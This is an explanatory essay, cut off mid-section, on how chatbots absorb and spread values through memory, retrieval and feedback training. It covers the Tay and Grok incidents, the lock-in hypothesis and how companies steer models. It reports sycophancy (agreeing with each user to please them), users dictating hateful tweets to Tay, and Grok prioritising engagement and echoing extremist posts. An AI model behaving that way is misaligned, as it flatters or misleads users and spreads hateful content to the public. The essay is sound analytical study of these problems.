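# How chatbots take up ideologies, values and interests from conversations and pass them on

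## What a chatbot is built from and where conversations enter it

A chatbot is a computer program that responds in ordinary language to whatever a person types or says to it. OpenAI's ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and its rivals include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People ask these programs for recipes and computer code, but also about immigration, abortion and tax. The political and moral content in the answers might come from the people who chat with the program, the company that makes it, or the wording of the question.

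The *model* is a very large set of numbers, together with the code that uses them to produce text. The *chatbot* is the product people talk to, which combines a model with instructions, memory and tools such as web search. A company can change the product without changing the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which tested five chatbot configurations daily for a month, warns that the provider chooses the model version, the instructions and the search system, and may change any of them without notice. A user who gets a different political answer in October than in September cannot tell from the answer which part changed.

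### Values, ideologies and interests

A *value* is a consideration about what is good or important that an answer states or relies on. For example, when a user argues for a four-day working week, a chatbot might reply that parents would see more of their children, which relies on the value of family life, or warn about lost output, which relies on the value of prosperity.

An *ideology* is a connected set of values and beliefs about how society should be run, usually shared by a group. Wanting Fridays off is not an ideology, but people who want this often also support trade unions and legal limits on working hours, so someone who knows one of these opinions can make a fair guess at the others.

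An *interest* is what would make a person or group better off, whether or not they say so. For example, a waiter on hourly pay may support a four-day week but would lose a fifth of their income if their employer cut their hours and kept the hourly rate the same.

When somebody says that a chatbot "is left-wing", they may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The chatbot *expresses* a stance: its answers favour one side. Anyone can check this by collecting answers. The term *expressed values* covers what such a check finds, with no claim that the chatbot holds those values as a person would.
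- The chatbot *holds* a stance: something in the model produces the same position across wordings, users and days, and affects its output even where nobody asked for an opinion. A pile of answers to one questionnaire cannot establish that.
- The chatbot *serves* a group's interest: its answers leave that group better off. This is a claim about consequences, and it can be true of a chatbot that never voices an opinion.

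A chatbot can express a position without holding it, and can serve someone's interests by doing so. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everyone might support the four-day week when talking to an employee and oppose it when talking to an employer. It holds neither position, but it may still serve the company that owns it if people return to a product that flatters them. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user *sycophancy*.

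### How a company makes a model and a chatbot

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are nearly random. After each guess, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to make "right" or "around" more likely and "refrigerator" less likely. The text comes from the public internet (including blogs and forum posts), partners, users, paid trainers and researchers. OpenAI filters out some material, such as hate speech and spam. The remaining text includes many people arguing, so to predict it well, the model has to predict their arguments too.

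*Post-training* then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. The model first trains on examples of ideal responses written by people or earlier models. It then writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. OpenAI has to choose how much each signal counts, because the mathematics doesn't determine the right mix. Anthropic also uses a list of written principles, called a constitution, which is based partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, these principles guide both the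 training and the judgments about the model's outputs.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. The model reads it as text, so the company can change it quickly, without any training. When an update in April 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery. It then began restoring the older model, which took about another day.

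### Five ways for an opinion to get in

The last two parts of the product are memory and live search, and conversations can enter the chatbot through both. There are five routes in total, and the other three are the conversation itself and two kinds of training.

| Route | How long the effect lasts | Whether it reaches other people |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the current conversation | As long as that conversation | No |
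| Memory | Until the user deletes the information or the software revises it | No, unless the company also trains on it |
| Retrieval of public posts | While the post is public and searches find it | Yes: anyone whose question leads to the post |
| Training on user feedback | As long as the company uses the resulting model, and perhaps its successors | Yes: everyone who uses the model |
| Training on stored chats | The same; later deletion does not undo finished training | Yes: everyone who uses the model |

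Only training changes the weights. The other three routes change what text the model has in front of it when it answers.

Suppose the user writes three paragraphs in favour of the four-day week and asks whether a small bakery should adopt it. The model computes its reply from the whole conversation, including those paragraphs, so the reply may well lean towards the user's view. The paragraphs don't affect the reply to a stranger who asks the same question a minute later.

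*Memory* lets the opinion last beyond the conversation. It is information from a user's earlier conversations that the chatbot brings into later ones, typically as extra text that the user does not see. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over time, implemented memory in the simplest way, by adding a summary of past conversations to the system prompt. The study told the model to tailor its answers accordingly, without directly mentioning that it had the summary. Commercial versions are more elaborate. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in 2025 that builds a picture of the user from many chats, and released a much stronger version in June 2026.

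*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, counted 7,051 memory updates and found that the system had made over 95% of them automatically, without a direct command from the user. Weeks after the bakery chat, the same user might ask why staff keep quitting and get an answer that leans towards shorter hours. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) calls memory an indirect pathway because personal information can influence an answer without the user restating it. Deleting the old chat may not stop this, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

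*Retrieval* means that the chatbot looks something up while it answers. If the user publishes the argument on the social network X, Grok can find it there, since X describes a live search of public posts as one of Grok's features. Grok may then draw on the post when a stranger asks about working hours. It can no longer retrieve the post from X if the user deletes it or makes the account private. Private chats are not normally available for retrieval, but a user can publish one. xAI (2025) warns that search engines may index a Grok conversation once someone posts its share link publicly. Public posts can also end up in the pretraining text of a later model, and deleting them after that does not change the model.

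*User feedback* covers ratings, choices and other reactions that a company may use for training. If a user presses thumbs-up under an answer that praises the four-day week, that press may become part of a reward signal, as thumbs data did in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which went out to ChatGPT's users in general. One press among millions has almost no effect, but whatever a great many presses have in common can change the model's weights. The button does not record why anyone pressed it, and the user may have liked the opinion, the tidy layout or being agreed with. If most people reward agreement, the model learns to agree, and the case for the four-day week reaches only people who already believe it. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, distinguish two possible effects of feedback. It can shift a model for everyone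 towards the views of its audience, or it can teach the model to tell each user what that user's group prefers to hear.

Training on *stored chats* is harder to trace because the phrase covers different procedures. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that human reviewers read a subset of Gemini conversations, mark poor responses and suggest better ones, from which the models then learn. The reviewer, not the user, writes the suggested answer, so the user's argument for the four-day week might have no effect, or the reviewer might rewrite a one-sided reply into a balanced one. If a company instead trained a model to predict the users' own messages, the argument would be part of the text the model learned to imitate. Both procedures count as training on stored chats, but only the second gives the user's opinion much chance of influencing the model.

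### What the companies' policies allow

The large companies all allow themselves to learn from consumers' conversations. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI among the products that collect chats to improve their responses. The settings that control this differ by company. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that data sharing is on by default for personal accounts, free and paid, and that users can turn it off. xAI also lets users opt out. Google ties training to a setting called Keep activity. Microsoft lets users choose whether it trains on their Copilot conversations, and it excludes uploaded files from training. Meta trains on public posts but not on private messages in its apps, PolitiFact found, and it uses people's chats with Meta AI to choose the content and advertisements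 they see.

Anthropic writes in *Is my data used for model training?* that it uses chats for training if "you choose to allow us". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, is more critical of the same terms, noting that users had to switch training on before September 2025 and that those who object have since had to switch it off. Both descriptions are accurate, but the default determines whether Anthropic trains on the chats of people who never open the settings page.

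With nearly every chatbot, a user who has opted out of training may still hand over a whole conversation by pressing a thumbs button. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states this exception, and X and xAI make the same one for Grok. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, including when the feedback comes from business customers. Google collects the feedback along with context that can include the previous 24 hours of chats. People who rate answers therefore have a better chance of influencing a model than people who only talk to it, and they may not resemble other users.

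Chatbot companies mostly do not train on conversations from business accounts. OpenAI and xAI, for example, exclude them by default. Consumers can keep individual chats out of training by using temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini, incognito chats in Claude or private chats in Grok.

Opting out of training has limited effect. A ChatGPT user's opt-out applies only to new conversations. Anthropic also excludes older chats from future training, but its *How long do you store my data?* states that the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. Anthropic may also keep consenting users' chats, without their names, for up to five years; it keeps the chats of users who decline for 30 days. X's opt-out covers training by xAI, but X says Grok still learns from people's interactions with Grok-powered features such as recommendations.

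These policies describe what a company may do, but not how much of any model's behaviour comes from users' chats. X lists keeping Grok "politically unbiased" among the purposes of training on user data, which acknowledges that the data could affect Grok's politics. There is little other information on xAI's practice. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, gave the company zero for information on how it acquires its training data.

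### Three views of where the stances come from

One view is that chatbots absorb their users' beliefs and pass them on to others. Critics have said this of Grok and of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users got to post racist messages in 2016. A second view is that chatbots represent those who build and govern them, because companies choose the data, the principles, the raters and the system prompt, and governments pressure the companies. A third view is that a chatbot has no settled stance and only reflects the person asking, through the wording of the question and any information the product has stored about them.

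These views differ on four questions. The first is whether feedback from some users changes what a model tells everyone else or only makes the model more agreeable. The second is whether anyone can identify the values of a chatbot in use. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* notes that the positions a model gives on forced-choice questions change when it can answer freely. The third is whether users adopt the values expressed in a chatbot's answers. The fourth is whether those answers serve the interests of the user, the company, or whichever group supplied the most text and the most ratings.

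## The view that chatbots absorb their users' beliefs and pass them on

The idea that chatbots pick up their users' beliefs became widely known through two incidents. Microsoft's Tay publicly praised Hitler within a day of its launch in 2016, and xAI's Grok did the same within days of an update in 2025. Many onlookers concluded that users had taught them to, but a chatbot can repeat a user's words without learning anything from them.

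In a slower version of the view, which doesn't involve trolls, ordinary users and a chatbot confirm each other's beliefs over years until hardly anyone doubts them. This version is stronger, and a mathematical model supports it.

### What Tay repeated and what it made up

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the personality of a flippant 19-year-old. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay's speech was based on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Microsoft also meant it to learn from its conversations, and Walker (2016) quotes one of its developers as saying, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". Tay gained over 50,000 followers and posted over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, by which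 time it had posted many racist and antisemitic messages.

Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets. When a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever the user typed next. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the blog of the researcher Russell Thomas, found people exploiting this on 4chan's /pol/ board, whose members enjoy provoking respectable people. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' own words, in a report that the AI Incident Database preserves. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) examines tens of thousands of tweets, attributes almost all the objectionable ones to dictation, and blames a scripted rule that it says Microsoft should have removed before the launch. Such a rule works the same way every time, so following it is not learning. Users then posted screenshots showing only Tay's reply, which made Tay appear to be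 speaking for itself.

Tay also said things that nobody had typed for it to copy. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up". Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". These replies might have come from tweets that other users sent Tay that day, in which case users did teach it something. They might equally have come from text that Microsoft collected before the launch, or from software joining phrases with no regard for sense, which is how the Gervais answer reads.

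Microsoft's first statement, which Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduces, assumed that Tay was learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users, since so many of them had goaded or commanded it. The public still does not know how Tay's learning worked, or whether anything it learned took effect within those 16 hours. Good evidence would be Tay repeating one user's claim, unprompted, in a reply to a stranger. The well-known examples show an offensive answer but don't trace it to the user who supplied it.

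### What xAI said about Grok

Grok's case is better documented, and its developer, xAI, itself said that users' posts had affected the answers. On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk, xAI's owner, announced that Grok had improved significantly. By 8 July Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a widely viewed exchange in which Grok accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in a flood, then sneered at her surname, which is common among Ashkenazi Jews. The user had only asked "Who is this lady?", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*. Users provoked Grok only after this. One asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts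 then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

xAI apologised at the end of that week. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use, it said, and they stayed live for 16 hours. In the company's words, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included. Its engineers ran experiments, including taking instructions out to see what changed, and blamed three:

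- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should take in the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".
- Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

xAI said that with these in place, Grok prioritized being engaging over its core values and reinforced whatever leaning users had already shown in a thread. If several people in a thread were making jokes about Jews, that was the tone for Grok to match.

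This account doesn't require Grok's weights to have changed. The posts influenced Grok because they were in its context when it wrote, and its instructions were to imitate them. One person's opinion can reach others this way, since everybody reading the thread saw the result. But the effect stops as soon as the company removes the instructions, whereas anything learned in the weights would remain.

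xAI's explanation has some gaps. A stray instruction is easier to forgive than a badly trained model, so the company had a motive to prefer it. It also fits the later, goaded posts better than the remark about the surname, which followed a neutral question. NPR pointed to a different instruction, added that weekend, not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI deleted that line on the Tuesday. Yet The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* found it back in the revised instructions with a demand for empirical evidence attached, which suggests that xAI did not consider it the culprit.

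In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted that any one line in the system prompt was enough and thought a change in training was more likely. A change in training would give users more possible influence, because xAI trains Grok on posts from X, which removes less hate speech than it did before Musk bought it. Messing granted that the training data could have become more hateful over time but said that outsiders could not tell without seeing it. A gradual change in the data would also not explain why Grok changed suddenly after one update. Grok's recovery does not show which cause was responsible, because xAI added a hate speech filter at the same time as it removed the old code.

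A smaller incident the following week is better evidence of a loop. Grok 4, the next version, has no surname. When people asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Grok was repeating to new people something it had said earlier and others had spread. This took about a week and happened through live search, without any training. xAI fixed the problem by adjusting the system prompt.

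### The lock-in hypothesis

Microsoft and xAI switched their bots off within a day because the output was plainly appalling. A chatbot that politely passes on a belief most users already half hold would not cause such alarm. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such beliefs can become permanent. Models learn what people believe, repeat it to them with added confidence, and then learn from people who believe it more firmly. Eventually a belief may reach *lock-in*, a state in which it dominates a population and is very hard to dislodge. Their examples of lock-in are geocentrism, which was false, and slavery, which was harmful.

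Their mathematical model has N agents, some human and some artificial, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. For example, bakers might want to know how much output a bakery loses by moving to a four-day week, when the true answer is 10 percent. At each step, every baker runs a trial. The results scatter randomly around 10 percent, so one baker might find 6 percent and another 13.

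Each belief in the model has two parts: an estimate and a *precision*, which measures how much evidence the holder thinks is behind it. For the bakers, precision amounts to a number of trials. If one person has an estimate m with precision p, and hears from somebody else an estimate n with precision q, Bayes' theorem tells them to combine the two like this:

combined estimate = (p × m + q × n) / (p + q)

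combined precision = p + q

A baker runs one trial and gets an estimate of 6, then hears from a colleague who ran two trials and got 12. If the colleague's evidence is separate from the baker's own, the baker should weight each estimate by its number of trials, which gives (1 × 6 + 2 × 12) / 3 = 10, with three trials' worth of confidence.

Suppose a single baker talks to a chatbot that has no information about bakeries. The baker reports a loss of 6 percent, based on one trial, and the chatbot adopts that estimate. Later the baker consults the chatbot, which reports 6 percent from one trial, and the baker mistakes this for a second, independent result. The baker then tells the chatbot there were two trials. The chatbot accepts this, and at the next consultation the baker counts three. The estimate stays at 6 percent, but confidence in it grows with every exchange, even though there was only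 one trial.

Qiu and colleagues think real users and companies both make this mistake. Users treat a chatbot as a neutral third party, and companies treat users' preferences as an independent source of truth, even though the chatbot has already influenced those preferences.

People usually discount what they hear from others, and the model represents this with a *trust matrix*, a grid that records how much weight each agent gives to each of the others. For a chatbot and three users it looks like this:

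| | Trust in the chatbot | in user A | in user B | in user C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User C | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a trust of 0, the listener ignores the speaker. At 0.1, the listener counts ten reported trials as one, and at 1, they take the speaker's stated precision at face value. Trust can exceed 1 if the listener rates the speaker above themselves. λ₁ is the chatbot's trust in each user and represents how strongly training draws on users' preferences. λ₂ is each user's trust in the chatbot. The remaining zeros mean that users never talk to each other.

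Whether the echo dies away or builds up depends on what happens to a piece of evidence on one round trip, from the users to the chatbot and back. The chatbot hears from N − 1 users and gives each a weight of λ₁. Each user then gives the result a weight of λ₂. So every round trip multiplies the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold lies at

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Their example is N = 101, or a hundred users and one chatbot. If trust is 0.1 in each direction and every user starts with one trial, the chatbot counts a tenth of a trial from each user, ten in total. Each user then counts a tenth of those ten, which is one trial, so they get back exactly as much evidence as they put in. The product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. Trust of 0.09 gives a product of 0.81, and trust of 0.11 gives 1.21. After twenty round trips, less than 2 percent of the old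 evidence remains in the first case, while in the second it counts about 45 times over.

Real trials add up steadily, one per step, while the echo grows exponentially, so each new trial eventually makes no visible difference to what anybody believes. According to the theorem, the users' combined beliefs settle on the true value with probability zero above the threshold and probability one at or below it. Qiu and colleagues checked this numerically with 15 runs at each of three settings. At a product of 0.9, the group converged on the truth. At 1.0, it still moved towards the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, every run ended at a wrong value.

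The general theorem covers any pattern of trust, including cases where people talk to each other. Under this theorem, at least one agent ends up with a false belief if the matrix's *spectral radius* is above 1. The spectral radius measures how much the matrix amplifies something that passes through it repeatedly. A further result lets trust vary between users and change slowly over time.

### How false, and how much trust

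The bakers may settle on a wrong value that is still close to the right one. The theorem rules out arriving at exactly 10 percent, but it does not give the size of the error. The settled belief is still an average of everybody's trials, weighted toward the early ones. If single trials miss by about 10 points in random directions, the average of a hundred first trials typically misses by about one point. The bakers might settle on 11 percent, which is false by the theorem's standard but accurate enough for baking.

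The danger is greater when the early errors are all in the same direction. Suppose the first trials all took place in August, when trade is slow. Bakers who learned in the ordinary way would correct the figure over the winter. Bakers above the threshold would keep giving the August trials most of the weight and would become more confident in them every month. The same would happen if a better oven changed the true figure. The better reason to worry about lock-in is that people stop being able to learn, even if what they believe today is roughly right.

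The threshold is probably harder to cross than it looks. With a million users, the formula seems to require hardly any trust, but Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that this doesn't follow, because people trust each member of a large group less. A poll of five million strangers, for example, may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The same may hold for a chatbot's training. If training gives each of N users 1/N of the weight, then (N − 1)λ₁ is about 1 for any large N, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. Training on user feedback doesn't set λ₁ explicitly, and ratings don't come with a stated number of trials, so it is hard to say on which side of the threshold any real chatbot falls.

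In this model, personalising chatbots makes lock-in harder to reach, though it may do harm in other ways. Qiu and colleagues argue that tailoring a model to each user only shrinks the echo chamber, from one for everyone to a small one per person. But with one user and one chatbot, N is 2, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1. At a trust of 0.1, which was enough to reach the threshold with a hundred users, the product is only 0.01.

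### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues simulated the process in ordinary language with 100 agents, each a copy of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Another copy played an authority with supposed expertise. The topics were four posts from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The opinions were that the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on political spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, that population decline is good for future generations, that public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, and that history will judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure by her own ideals for not retiring from the Supreme Court.

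Each agent began with an opinion taken from Reddit. In every round, the authority saw the agents' opinions and offered its own, and the agents then updated theirs in under ten words. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each opinion from 0 to 1 between two opposite extremes. On all four topics, the agents ended up bunched together near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they started in two camps with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

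The simulation shows a population losing its variety when everybody consults one source that learns from them, but it doesn't show the mechanism in the theorem. In the mathematical model, people average their estimates, so a balanced group ends up near the middle. The Ginsburg group started near the middle and moved to one end, which averaging cannot produce.

The instructions may account for some of the difference. They told each agent not to call the question complex and to take an "unambiguous stance", which rules out the middle of the scale. They also told the authority to choose one of the opinions already in circulation, so it was not supposed to average them. All the participants were also copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, so any leaning the model had would have pulled them all in the same direction.

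Groups that include people seem to behave differently from groups made up only of AI systems. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) discusses a study in which both kinds of group revised stories in a network. The all-AI groups lost diversity, while the mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites a study that found preliminary signs that opinions in mixed networks end up less polarised. Results from a hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano therefore probably overstate how quickly a hundred people would come to agree.

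### A year of real conversations

The third piece of evidence comes from actual users. WildChat is a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, through a website. Qiu and colleagues asked whether the users' own messages became less varied, and whether this sped up when a new version of a model arrived. It should speed up if people's beliefs come back to them through training, because each new version may have learned from more recent human data.

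For the main analysis, they removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use of the site. They had extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", from the corpus, and a clustering program had arranged these in a tree with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They then selected the 2.5 percent of concepts most connected with morality, politics or religion. To measure *lineage diversity*, they took random pairs of concepts and calculated how far down the tree they had to go to reach a branch that held both. "Trade union" and "overtime pay" might share a twig, while "trade union" and "baptism" might meet only at the trunk. A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are all the same.

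The researchers tested the effect of new chatbot versions with a *regression kink design*, which checks for a sudden bend in a trend on a particular date. Most other influences, such as a slowly changing audience, should bend the trend gradually. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, adjusting for language, time, conversation length and other differences.

Qiu and colleagues report these results for concepts related to values. The *p* value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

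| Test | Diversity of users' value-laden concepts | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the year | Fell | below 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations over the year | Rose | below 0.05 |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Trend turned down | below 0.05 |
| Switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Trend turned down | below 0.05 |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Trend turned down | below 0.05 |
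| Individual heavy users, after each new version | Fell | 0.07 |

The rise with GPT-3.5 Turbo fits the hypothesis poorly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for different kinds of tasks, but they admit that this does not explain why the gap persists for moral and political concepts. People may also have been finding new uses for a chatbot, which would make their messages more varied.

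The changes in the trend are the best evidence in the paper, but they are weaker under other measures. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, three alternative measures of value-laden diversity showed no significant drop, and one pointed towards an increase. The results for individual users are weaker still. Six combinations of measure and data all pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

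Even a solid drop would leave two large gaps. First, OpenAI may never have trained its models on these chats. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it doesn't matter as long as WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. Second, even if they do, a new version differs from the old one in more ways than having seen newer human text. It may be better at some tasks, refuse others, or write in another style, and any of these could change what people ask about on the day it arrives. The bend shows that something about the new version mattered, but Qiu and colleagues themselves write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". The data don't trace any opinion from users' feedback into a model, the step that Törnberg and colleagues tested with partisan ratings.

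The other gap is that the measure tracks subjects, while the hypothesis is about beliefs. A user who writes in favour of abortion and one who writes against it both contribute the concept "abortion". Lineage diversity could therefore stay the same even if a whole population adopted the same view, and it would fall if people on both sides stopped discussing anything else, even if nobody changed their mind.

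### Whether the loop has to end badly

Lock-in requires chatbots and users to influence each other, and Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured both directions of influence in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They assigned 266 people to read fixed statements on a controversial topic, debate it with a standard chatbot, or debate it with a chatbot that had personal information about them. The experiment covered 50 topics. Participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stance moved considerably towards the participant's. Personalisation increased the movement on both sides. Participants' personal stories were what most often led either side to shift.

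So chatbots do give way to users, but this happened within single conversations and would have vanished when they ended. It is therefore weak evidence about λ₁, which concerns what survives into training. The small effect on people is a bigger problem for the hypothesis because it suggests that λ₂ may be low. However, one debate is a short test, and a user who consults a chatbot every day without expecting an argument may be less guarded. Persuasion studies that Jiang and colleagues cite have also found chatbots' arguments as convincing as those of human writers.

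In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also model this loop, but reach a less pessimistic conclusion. They start from an older model of social learning in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. Each person gets only one piece of private evidence, at the start. An AI system learns a weighted average of people's beliefs and feeds it back to them. The population always reaches a consensus, with or without the AI, so the question is how close that consensus comes to the average of everyone's original evidence.

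In this model, an AI can improve a society's consensus. Even without AI, members of a large, close-knit group hear mostly from each other, so the group's evidence gets too much weight. An AI that gives a minority's beliefs extra weight can correct for this, at least while the two groups still mix to some extent. If the AI updates slowly, some ways of weighting the training data improve the consensus across a wide range of societies. If it updates quickly, it keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped, and no weighting works across such a range, though one may still improve the consensus in a particular society.

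Acemoglu and colleagues also find that several smaller systems, each learning from people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in every society they consider, even when the systems update quickly. Replacing them with one system for everybody makes learning worse on at least one topic. On this account, the harm depends on how often a company retrains its model, whose beliefs the model learns from, and how many people rely on the same model, so a feedback loop between people and AI is not enough on its own to produce lock-in.

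### From facts to values

The mathematical models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues both assume that people are estimating a quantity with a true value. How much bread a bakery would lose by moving to a four-day week is such a quantity, but how much the baker ought to care about the staff's evenings may not be, and in any case no trial will measure it. Many of the political questions people ask chatbots involve both, and someone may be wrong about the lost bread while having defensible views about how much the staff's evenings matter.

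The part about confidence does apply to values. A user who mentions a moral conviction to a chatbot and hears it repeated may take this as agreement from an impartial party, whether or not there is any fact to agree about. Repetition may even affect values more than factual beliefs, because there are no new trial results to correct people.

The claim that people end up with false beliefs does not carry over to values. Where there is no true answer, the model can predict only that people will come to agree, and agreement is sometimes an improvement. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a society might lock in. Opinion on slavery used to be far more divided than it is now, so a measure of diversity would have recorded the spread of abolitionism as a loss. Showing that a chatbot had locked in a bad value would take a moral argument as well as a statistical one.

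Averaging is also a poor description of how people change their minds about values. Two estimates of 6 and 12 percent have a sensible midpoint, but there is none between the view that abortion is murder and the view that it is a woman's right. A chatbot that tried to average the two might state a position that neither side recognises. The simulation avoided this problem by telling the authority to pick one of the existing opinions, but the theorem does not apply to that procedure.

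Even people who take the loop seriously don't know how it will turn out in the long run. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the same loop, in which models learn from human behaviour that models increasingly shape, and calls its consequences "genuinely unknown". It also describes a risk that doesn't depend on the loop. If a large part of a population consults the same few systems about important decisions, any bias in those systems will push all the decisions the same way at once.

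Better evidence would require an experiment, and Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are in the best position to run one. A company could train two versions of a model, one with last year's user feedback and one without it, and randomly assign users to them. If training passes users' beliefs back to them, the two groups should gradually diverge in what they believe and how sure they are of it. Outsiders could run a smaller experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others. This would measure how much the answers change users' beliefs, but not whether users' beliefs feed back into the model.

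## The view that chatbots speak for those who build and govern them

The companies that could run such an experiment also choose the text a model learns from, the people who rate its answers, the principles behind the ratings and the wording of the system prompt. Users can influence these choices only where a company lets them. So it is natural to suspect that a chatbot expresses the politics of its makers, or of the governments that can give them orders.

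### Where a company can steer a model

No company can read all its pretraining text, but it chooses the sources and filters, and somebody has to decide what counts as hate speech or spam. Some of the text's other effects on a chatbot are probably less deliberate. Baysha and Trofimov looked for such an effect in *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI* (2026). They asked the free version of GPT-5, in English, to explain as a political consultant how Russia and Ukraine came into conflict. The 958-word answer described Russia as trying to keep Ukraine under its influence, and the West as giving the protesters of 2013–14 political support and talking to the opposition. They think the model picked up this framing from Western texts. That is plausible, but they examined only one answer, and they judged it against their own view that the change of government in Kyiv in 2014 was a coup. A Ukrainian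 reader might find the same answer too favourable to Russia.

Post-training gives the company more direct control, because the company writes the instructions for the people who rate answers. These instructions can have political effects without mentioning politics. If a company tells raters to prefer answers that are considerate towards vulnerable people, they may score a reply about a bakery's four-day week higher when it focuses on tired staff than when it focuses on profit margins, and the model then learns to focus on tired staff.

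Written principles make some of these choices public. In the method Anthropic developed for Claude, a model picks the better of two draft answers according to a principle, and developers use these picks to train the model much as they would use a human rater's. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 favours balanced information on contested political questions and discourages Claude from volunteering its own opinions. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also makes neutrality the default, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery, which ChatGPT should plainly call wrong. OpenAI had to decide which moral questions are settled to write that exception, though few people would object to it. The Model Spec also ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions above the user's.

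The system prompt is the crudest of these tools and the fastest, since changing it requires no training.

### Three models with chosen politics

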